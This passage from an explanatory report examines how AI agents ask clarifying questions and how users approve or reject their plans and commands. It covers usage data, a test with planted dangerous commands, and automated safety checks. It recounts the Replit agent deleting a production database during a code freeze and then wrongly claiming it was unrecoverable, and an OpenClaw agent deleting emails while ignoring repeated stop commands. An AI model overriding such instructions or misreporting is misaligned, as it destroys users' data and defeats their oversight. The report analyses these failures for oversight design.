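Twelve people then used the system for an hour, running three tasks at once, one of which was to order a pizza. They gave it a usability score of 75 out of 100, and five of the 12 agreed that they would like to use it frequently. All of them used the full system, so the study can't separate the effect of editing plans from the effects of its other features.

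*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison by having the same people use two similar-looking versions of a planning tool. One version also lets them comment on a chosen part of the plan and make larger changes to its structure. Because people edit the plan in both versions, the design can show which kinds of editing help, but not whether people should edit the plan at all.

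### Showing what a plan would do

He and colleagues suggest that people might judge plans better if they could see what each step would lead to. The software could display each step's action next to it, or the agent could do a trial run in a simulation and let the user inspect the outcome. In the currency task, a trial run would have shown only one exchange, although the user had asked for two.

No one has tested either idea with people, but a trial run could also reveal what a plan leaves out. If the assistant filled in the restaurant's booking form and stopped before sending it, the host would see an empty box labelled "dietary requirements" and might remember the guest with coeliac disease.

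## Usage records: how often assistants ask and users interrupt

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the tasks and knew what a good result looked like. Companies that run AI models have logs of huge numbers of sessions in which people worked on their own tasks, but no record of what those people wanted. How often an assistant asks clarifying questions depends partly on what its developer trained it to do, so this section starts with the developers' own guidance.

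### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave. In one of its examples, a user types "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such accidents, OpenAI wants its models to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

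Under a guideline in the October 2025 version, the assistant should first try to fill gaps from the conversation, the user's files or the web, and ask only if it is still unsure. It should weigh the damage a wrong assumption could do against the user's time and the delay. This is the value-of-information rule without numbers. OpenAI would rather the assistant state an assumption the user can correct than ask a trivial question. Unless a wrong guess would do too much harm or the task is too unclear, the assistant should usually attempt the task and mention what would help it do better.

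Four of the examples show where OpenAI draws the line:

| Request | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| Help with a Valentine's card for a husband | Ask about the tone and any shared memories |
| Popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, and offer to switch |
| The roster of the Giants | Ask which team, unless the assistant remembers that the user supports one |
| Translate code to JavaScript and output only code | Choose where the code will run and note it in a comment |

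The second and third requests both contain a name with several meanings, and OpenAI doesn't explain why the assistant should ask about only one of them. It's probably because most people who ask about colleges in Rochester mean the city in New York, whereas two of the Giants teams are about equally famous in the United States. In the last example, another program may be waiting for the code, and receiving a question instead would break that program.

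OpenAI also wants the assistant to assume that users have goals and preferences similar to those of an average, reasonable person. But the average guest can eat gluten, so OpenAI's guideline helps only if the assistant recognises that a wrong assumption about food could make someone ill.

OpenAI puts more weight on caution for agents. When the user's goals are unclear, an agent should try to minimise irreversible harm, sometimes by changing the action. For example, if a user asks it to delete old promotional emails, OpenAI prefers that the agent propose archiving them instead, so that a wrong guess does little harm.

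In another example, a user asks for a business trip to London and gives the dates, the departure airport and the part of town. The assistant replies with a list of terms to confirm before it books anything. Three of them weren't in the request: non-stop flights, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. The user can settle all three with one reply, but a user who skims the list and approves it also authorises the budget.

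OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version groups the guidance under five values, including faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

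The change seems modest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The emphasis on memory could affect how often assistants ask. An assistant that remembers which Giants the user supports doesn't need to ask, but it might also fail to ask when it should, for example by assuming the user wants "somewhere quiet" because they did for last year's dinner.

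Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on general judgment. It published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and from pleasing the user. They want Claude to care about people's deeper interests and intentions. They accept that rules make a model more predictable and its mistakes easier to identify, but say that rules often fail in situations nobody foresaw.

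They also worry about what a model learns from a narrow rule. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. A rule that Claude must always ask before acting could presumably have the same effect, and produce an assistant that asks about details, such as the shape of a table, to avoid blame for the result.

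OpenAI therefore names the two downsides and shows how it would weigh them in sample cases, while Askell and Carlsmith explain why they would leave most of the weighing to the model. The two approaches overlap in practice. OpenAI lets hints from the user override its guideline, and weighing the downsides takes judgment, while Askell and Carlsmith favour firm rules where mistakes would be severe. Neither company puts a figure on the downside of a needless question.

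These documents also don't show how the models behave. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models don't fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind revisions to the Spec, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

### Questions built into products

The product around a model also affects how often it asks. OpenAI's deep research feature, launched in 2025, asked the user a few questions before starting a search that could take half an hour. A wrong guess would waste the whole search, so asking every time makes sense even though some users won't need it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool for asking multiple-choice questions and a Plan Mode in which it proposes a plan before changing any files.

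Other features let users correct the model without being asked a question. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking has been able to show a plan at the start of an answer since March 2026, so that users can redirect it while it works. OpenAI presents this as a way to get a suitable result without extra turns. It also makes usage records harder for researchers to interpret. If people make the same corrections earlier, the number of complaints about finished answers will fall even though the model misunderstands requests just as often.

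### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines ordinary use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Its basic unit is a turn, which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify each session and group the reasons for stopping, rather than reading the sessions themselves.

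In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but their interruptions increased more slowly than Claude Code's questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, which is plausible. But a complex task also involves more decisions, so an agent that asked about a fixed share of its decisions, chosen at random, would show the same pattern. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect the count. An agent that asks more often on complex tasks also may not do so on dangerous ones. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, agents asked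 only slightly more often, if at all, when a mistake would be hard to undo.

The reasons for stopping and interrupting are more informative than the totals:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
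| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were to ask what a vague request meant. A third were to get information or access that the agent lacked, such as a test result or a password. Those stops don't concern what the user wants, and even a perfectly specified request would not have prevented most of them.

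Choices between approaches are the largest group and the hardest to interpret. Suppose three users each ask for a way to store customer records, and the agent offers each of them the same three kinds of database. One user recognises the right one at once, another forms a preference while reading, and the third doesn't care and picks the first option to get rid of the question. These cases correspond to Ram and colleagues' underexpressed, indeterminate and underconstrained details, but each user leaves the same record, a click on one of three options.

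People interrupt for equally mixed reasons. At least 14% of interruptions came from people who had enough help or wanted to take over, so the work may well have been going smoothly. The 32% that supplied context or corrections are the clearest sign of misunderstanding. Some of these gave the agent information it needed but had not asked for, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that agents seldom ask about a restriction nobody has mentioned.

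### Why experienced users approve and interrupt more

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how people supervise, although the first looks like growing trust and the second like growing dissatisfaction. For example, an agent might need ten actions to rename a field throughout a program and be about to change the wrong file on the fourth. A new user sees an approval prompt before each action, so they can refuse the fourth and explain why without interrupting. An experienced user who has switched the prompts off catches the same mistake by watching the agent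 work and interrupting it when the wrong file appears.

The explanation is convincing but limited, and it means the rise from 5% to 9% doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. They could be catching fewer, since a newcomer's refusals don't count as interruptions. To compare the two groups, researchers would have to add refusals to interruptions, then find out how many mistakes each group missed.

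Other things may contribute to the trends. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people finding the setting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. The most experienced users are unusually heavy users. The figures on automatic approval cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it long before they reached 750 sessions.

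Even at the higher rate, users leave most work uninterrupted. A typical session has about four turns, according to a later Anthropic study. If each turn had an independent 9% chance of an interruption, about 31% of four-turn sessions would be interrupted at least once, compared with 19% at the newcomers' rate of 5%. If the reasons in the table applied equally to experienced users, they would interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns. Such a low rate could mean that they were mostly satisfied, corrected the agent after it finished, or weren't watching.

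Interruptions can also fall for good reasons. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This looks like a real improvement, since the agent did better with less help. The staff figures don't contradict the trend among experienced users, because they compare one group at different dates, and the models and the product improved over that period.

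Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models, though it could see only single actions, not whole sessions. Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as involving a person in some way, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users, who delegate more, may bring more of the complex tasks. Either way, people seem to be least involved in the tasks that are easiest to misunderstand. But only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, so users could have repaired most mistakes once they noticed them.

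Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It would prefer a requirement that people be able to monitor an agent and step in. The company sells these agents and benefits if they run with fewer pauses, but its argument depends on whether experienced users actually watch the agents, not on its motives. A record of interruptions shows only that some of them were watching some of the time.

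### Knowing the subject

Experience with a tool is different from knowledge of the task. A programmer with 750 sessions may be asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language, and an accountant with three sessions may know exactly what a monthly report must contain. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines knowledge of the task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

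The researchers had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each to the user or Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change.

Claude made about 30% of the decisions about what to do. Users may have been glad to leave these decisions to Claude, so the figure alone isn't a sign of trouble. But some may have been guesses about things users cared about, which they accepted without noticing. The model that counted the decisions could only include those it found in the transcript, so it may have missed assumptions that neither side mentioned.

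The model also rated how well each user understood the task. In sessions by apparent novices, each user message led to about five agent actions and 600 words of output. In expert sessions, it led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. An accountant who states which rules a script must enforce leaves fewer details for the agent to work out, so it can do more before it needs further instructions.

People who knew the subject also got better results. By the strictest measure, which required evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation, novice sessions succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. The researchers compared sessions that matched in kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupation.

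The gap was also large in sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user:

| Sessions that hit trouble | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence | 4% | 15% |
| At least partial success | 60% | about 80% |
| Failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. A working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to see what has gone wrong and redirect the agent, and deeper expertise adds only a little. The experiments on plan review also support this.

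But part of the result may come from how the model classified users as experts. One of the three signals it used was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. The study therefore can't show independently that experts correct the agent more often, because correcting the agent counted towards being rated an expert. The same signal could inflate the link between expertise and success. If an agent went wrong and the user couldn't explain why, that could count towards a novice rating, and the session was also more likely to fail.

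The other two signals, precise instructions and requests to check particular things, are more useful in practice. They suggest that an agent shouldn't just ask more questions when a user seems unfamiliar with a task, since a novice may not have answers. Showing examples or explaining the options, as Saracay and colleagues propose, would probably help more.

### Ordinary chat

Coding agents have unusual users and results that are unusually easy to check, whereas *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary conversations with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat to conversations between people. The study labelled how the two sides established or repaired their understanding. The language models were three times less likely than people to initiate clarification and sixteen times less likely to make follow-up requests. Early failures also predicted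 later breakdowns.

The comparison probably makes the models look worse than they were. In the conversations between people, one person played a clerk helping the other to find restaurants, hotels and trains. A clerk can't reserve a table without knowing the day and the number of guests, but many chatbot users want an explanation that needs no clarification. Early failures are also linked to later breakdowns, but a hard or confused request could cause both. The models are several generations old, so the figures describe early chatbots better than assistants in late 2026.

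Even so, the pattern is quite different from the one in Claude Code, where, on complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Better models may not be the only reason. A coding agent works for minutes on something the user would rather not redo, so a question can save more work. In chat, the user can respond to a poor answer within seconds, so guessing first is often reasonable.

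That makes the user's next message important evidence, but it is hard to count correctly. If the host replies "make it eight o'clock", the assistant may have misread the request, the host may have changed plans, or the host may have had no time in mind until seeing half past seven. The reply corrects a misunderstanding only in the first case. A classifier that reads the transcript can separate some of these cases, for example when the host writes "I said eight", but must guess at others.

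Changes to a product's wording can also distort the counts. In March 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant so that it ended fewer replies with teasers such as "If you want…". A program that counted every closing offer as an attempt to clarify would have recorded a sudden drop, even though the model had not become less likely to ask what people meant.

### Needed questions and contented users

Researchers can't determine whether a question was needed unless they know what the assistant would have done without it. Suppose an assistant asks whether to keep the old files, the user says yes, and the assistant keeps them. If it would have kept them anyway, the question changed nothing. A log that contains only the question and the answer doesn't show whether the assistant would have kept the files without asking.

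Companies could collect the missing information fairly easily. Before each question, the agent could record which answer it expects and what it would do by default. The company could then count how often the answer changed the action. Even a question that changes the action only once in 50 times is worth asking if that one answer stops the agent from deleting a customer database. But if people nearly always confirm the default and mistakes are easy to fix, the agent should state its assumption and carry on.

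A user's silence is harder to interpret. Anthropic's study of expertise uses passing tests, saved work and explicit thanks as evidence of success, but someone who gets exactly what they wanted may just close the window. Managers had slightly higher rates of verified success than software engineers, and the researchers suggest that managers may only be more likely to confirm they got what they asked for.

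When a user doesn't correct an answer, it can also be because they missed a mistake. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered clarifying questions accepted more of the correct answers unchanged, but also more of the faulty ones. In a usage log, both would appear as conversations without a correction. A company that trained its assistant to reduce corrections would then reward questions that make people check less, as well as questions that lead to better answers.

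A company could randomly withhold an assistant's optional questions in low-risk sessions to see how asking affects later corrections. To learn whether asking improves the results, the company would also need a measure that doesn't depend on users noticing faults. For software, it could run a hidden test or check whether the user has to repair the same code a week later. For a dinner, someone would have to ask the host afterwards whether everyone could eat the food.

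## Approving and rejecting actions: usage data, a test and two incidents

An approval leaves a clearer record than silence because the user has to click before the agent can continue. But the click doesn't show whether the user read the request or would have understood it. Anthropic has published figures on how people respond to approval prompts and plan reviews in Claude Code, and a test of how often people refuse an action they clearly should.

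### What each display lets the user judge

In a coding agent, an approval prompt often shows a command for the computer to run. Claude Code users can allow it, refuse it, or choose not to be asked the same question again. The prompt shows the exact command, so users can check details such as a folder name. It may not explain why the agent proposed the command or what the agent will do next, and it is little use to someone who doesn't know what the command does.

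Plan review happens earlier and covers more of the task. Replit, whose agent builds apps from descriptions in ordinary language, describes a typical version in *Plan Mode*. The agent writes an ordered list of tasks, which the user can refine by chatting or approve by clicking "Start building". The agent changes no code or data until the user approves the list. The user can judge whether the agent has understood the aim and whether a step is missing, but can't check commands that the agent hasn't written yet.

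In the dinner example, a prompt to pay a deposit of $120 lets the host catch a wrong amount. Seeing the plan lets the host notice that it doesn't include asking the kitchen about gluten. The host still needs the later check after approving a good plan, because in the experiment by He and colleagues, many tasks with sound plans failed over a detail such as an amount or a date.

### How often people approve

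Claude Code users approve 97% of approval prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article from March, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the approval rate for prompts as 93%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a change in behaviour or a different sample.

Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off altogether. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that people see.

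Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve many actions stop paying close attention to them. The rate alone doesn't establish this, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 out of 100 commands if 97 were what they wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

If dangerous commands are rare, researchers can also learn almost nothing from the approval rate about how users respond to them. Suppose 5 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous and users refuse 30 in total. The approval rate is 97% whether they refused all five dangerous ones or none. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to know which commands are dangerous.

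### A test with planted commands

Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command, but never ran it.

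The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, which it calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the danger, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

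The automated check caught 937 commands and missed 116. The testers refused only 6 of those 116, so they added very little here as a second line of defence. Adding their judgement to the check would have raised the number caught to 943.

Every planted command was dangerous, so a large share of harmless commands could explain the 13.6% only indirectly. Someone who has just approved thirty harmless commands has little reason to expect a dangerous one.

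Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This supports the idea of approval fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when the command would appear. If the timing depended on how a session went, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

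Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. They may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, or not understood the commands. They also had little to lose, because the code wasn't theirs. People working on their own projects may be more careful, but they would have to be more than six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command to match the automated check. If hosts missed the same share of bad payments as the testers did of dangerous commands, the approval prompt for the deposit in the off-switch calculation would be worth about 0.8 instead of 6.

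The comparison leaves out false alarms. A check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 but been unusable. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version of its check on 10,000 real actions by its own staff, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. That is low enough to be practical, especially since the agent can usually find another way to continue.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the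 safety systems flagged. Flagging more harmless sessions with the automated check would lower that mode's percentage even if the check prevented no harm.

### Why people reject more plans than prompts

Habituation may be one reason developers reject 3% of prompts but 39% of plans. According to Anthropic, developers face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. They presumably see far fewer plans, so approving them is less likely to become automatic.

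But plans may deserve rejection more often. A plan contains many decisions, and the user can object to any of them, whereas most commands are small steps in work the user has already asked for. Suppose a plan involves ten independent decisions and the user dislikes 5% of such decisions. A user who checks every decision will object to about 40% of plans but only 5% of prompts that show one decision each. That is close to the gap in Anthropic's figures, even though this user checks plans and prompts equally carefully. People may also ask for plans mainly when a task is difficult or they haven't decided what they want.

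A plan also reveals more of the user's intent than a single command does. A person who reads "add a login page, then email all existing customers" can realise that they don't want the email, but a command to install a software package gives them nothing comparable to react to. Rejecting a plan may also be part of refining it. In Replit's version, for example, a user who wants something different keeps chatting instead of approving, without losing any finished work.

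These explanations are compatible, and we can't separate them using Anthropic's figures. Researchers could put the same unwanted deletion in a plan for some people and in an approval prompt for others, and vary how many harmless requests came before it. They could also add a plain description of the command's effect to half of the prompts. If people refused far more of the dangerous commands when they saw the description, the prompts' wording would be a large part of the problem.

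The 39% rejection rate also doesn't show that people are good at reviewing plans, because they may have rejected some sound plans and approved some faulty ones. In He and colleagues' experiment, people often made sound plans worse and trusted faulty ones.

### An automated check as the default

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to approval prompts.

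The case for this design is that people's attention is limited and approval prompts waste it. If software handles the routine commands, users see fewer questions, and each one is more likely to matter. Brennan's advice to confirm only risky steps has the same aim. The change also partly protects people who would otherwise have switched approval off. In March, Anthropic described the check as a substantial improvement for them, but arguably worse for anyone who reads every prompt carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

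The main objection is that a check for danger doesn't establish what the user wanted. Anthropic's designers tried to account for intent by having the check also consider whether the user authorised the action. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared copy of the code. The check would block this because the request is vague, the deletion is permanent, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

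Judging authorisation was harder than recognising danger. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted. The March version of the check missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

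An action can also be safe but wrong. A check for danger wouldn't stop an agent from sorting a report by date when the user needed it by region. Nor would it block a free booking at a restaurant that can't cater for a guest with coeliac disease, unless it had information about the guest. Approval prompts at least give the user a chance to notice that the work is going wrong. Some of the 3% that users reject may be mistakes of this kind, which users would now have to catch by watching the agent, reviewing a plan or checking the result.

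### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the program. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, an instruction file in the project also required the agent to get explicit permission before making any changes and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

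The agent deleted the production database anyway. This database, which held the app's live data, contained records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin later said that the data was real but the app was only a demo. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature. The Stack suggests that he should have read the manual instead of believing the agent. That is a reasonable criticism of how he handled the recovery, but it doesn't excuse the deletion.

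Many reports repeat the agent's explanation that it "panicked" when the database appeared to be empty. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model wrote it afterwards in reply to an angry user, and the same agent was wrong about the backup. The setup better explains how the deletion was possible. Replit used one database for previews, testing and live data, and the agent could change it. The freeze was only a written instruction to the model. According to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin complained on July 20 that users had no way to enforce a freeze, and wrote that the agent had broken the freeze again seconds later.

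An ordinary approval prompt might not have saved the data. According to its output, the agent ran "npm run db:push", which contains no reference to deletion or live data. Someone who builds apps by describing them in ordinary language could easily have approved that command. A prompt warning that 1,206 executive records would be lost would have been much harder to approve by mistake.

Replit changed several parts of the product afterwards:

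- **Separate databases.** It began giving each app one database for development and another for live data.
- **A clearer display.** In August, Palmer (2025), Replit's head of developer relations, announced a new database screen that made the two easier to tell apart. The agent also gained access to Replit's documentation, which covers recovery.
- **Plan mode.** In September, Replit (2025) introduced the mode in which users can discuss and plan work before the agent changes anything.

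Separating the databases does the most to prevent a repeat, because it works even if the agent misunderstands or ignores an instruction. Replit states in its current documentation that the agent can't modify the production database and can read only a copy of it. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach the production database when the user publishes the app. Before publishing, Replit flags any change that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy, and waits for approval. This prompt comes at a natural stopping point and warns of possible data loss, so it is more likely to get the user's attention than a stream of commands to approve.

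Plan mode lets users ask questions without risking their code, but once they click "Start building" the agent can make changes again. SaaStr doubts that this is a real code freeze. A user who wants the agent to repair one page and leave everything else alone still has to state that restriction and rely on the agent to follow it.

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. She ran it on a Mac mini and controlled it from her phone. She asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she said this had worked on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent started deleting emails without asking.

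Her screenshot shows four attempts to intervene. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters. It kept running commands, so she ran to the computer and shut the agent down.

The number of emails lost is less certain than some reports suggest. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* mentions hundreds. A speaker quoted in Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026) said that the agent had deleted her entire inbox, but one command in the screenshot excluded recent emails and those on a list to keep. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails.

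Yue says the agent lost her instruction through compaction, a process described in OpenClaw's *Compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the software replaces the older messages with a summary. The complete conversation stays on the computer, but the model receives only the summary and the recent messages. By default, the software doesn't notify the user. If the summary includes the task of cleaning up an inbox but leaves out the condition about waiting, the model can't tell that the condition existed.

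This explanation is plausible, and it would explain why a small inbox had caused no trouble. But nobody has published a log that confirms it, and Yue wrote that she hadn't worked out everything. Before the incident, she had deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why her messages failed to stop the agent, since the software keeps recent messages intact. Her messages may not have reached the model while it was working, or it may have received them and carried on.

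Afterwards, the agent reported that it had saved a new rule in its memory requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. That would protect the instruction from compaction, but it would still be text that the model might not follow.

### Instructions and enforced limits

Lemkin and Yue had each stated the requirement that mattered before the incident, so a clarifying question about it would have added nothing. Both had asked their agents to seek approval, but the software let the agents act without it.

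An instruction in a conversation works only if the model still has it when it chooses an action, recognises that the action falls under it, and follows it. Yue's instruction seems to have failed because the model no longer had it. VelvetShark, who helps maintain OpenClaw, advises users in *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass* to put lasting rules in files, which the software reloads after compaction, but acknowledges that "Prompts aren't enforcement" and that files are not enough. Lemkin's rule, for example, was in a file, and the agent still broke it.

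When a limit is enforced, a separate part of the software checks whether the agent has permission before a command runs, and blocks the command if it doesn't. The limit therefore doesn't depend on the model's memory or judgement. If Yue's email account had let the agent read messages but not delete them, any delete command would have failed even after the agent forgot her instruction.

OpenClaw already had a feature of this kind. *Exec approvals* (2026), a page of its documentation from January, describes a setting under which a command runs only if the user's policy and a list of permitted commands both allow it and, where required, the user approves it. According to a later version of the page, agents can run commands without approval unless the user chooses stricter settings. Yue's settings at the time aren't public, so we don't know whether she had tried to use the feature.

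Asking her to approve every command might not have worked well either. Sorting a large inbox takes many commands, and after the first fifty she might have been no more attentive than Anthropic's testers. A better design would probably let the agent read all her email but delete nothing until it had shown her a single list of proposed deletions. She could take the emails she wanted to keep off the list and approve the rest, and the software would permit only those deletions. This would combine the overview of a plan with the precision of an approval prompt, though she would still have to read the list.

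Enforced limits have drawbacks too. Someone has to express them in terms software can check. "Never change the live database" is easy to enforce, but "never delete an email I might need" isn't, because software can't identify those emails. Strict limits also get in the way of legitimate work. Claude Code users have switched off many of their approval prompts, and they might switch off other limits that stop them too often.

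### What two incidents can show

The incidents show that agents can break a clear instruction to wait for approval, even when the user is an expert. The Replit case is also a strong argument for blocking agents from modifying the live database, which would prevent them from deleting it whatever the reason for their mistake. The OpenClaw case supports a similar conclusion less firmly, because its cause and Yue's settings remain uncertain.

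The two incidents can't show how often this happens. People post when an agent deletes their data, but not when it waits as instructed. Most of what we know about both incidents also comes from the users' own posts and screenshots. There have been other cases, including one from April 2026 that caused a 30-hour outage, recorded in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). But even with more cases, we couldn't calculate a rate without knowing in how many sessions an agent received such an instruction and followed it.
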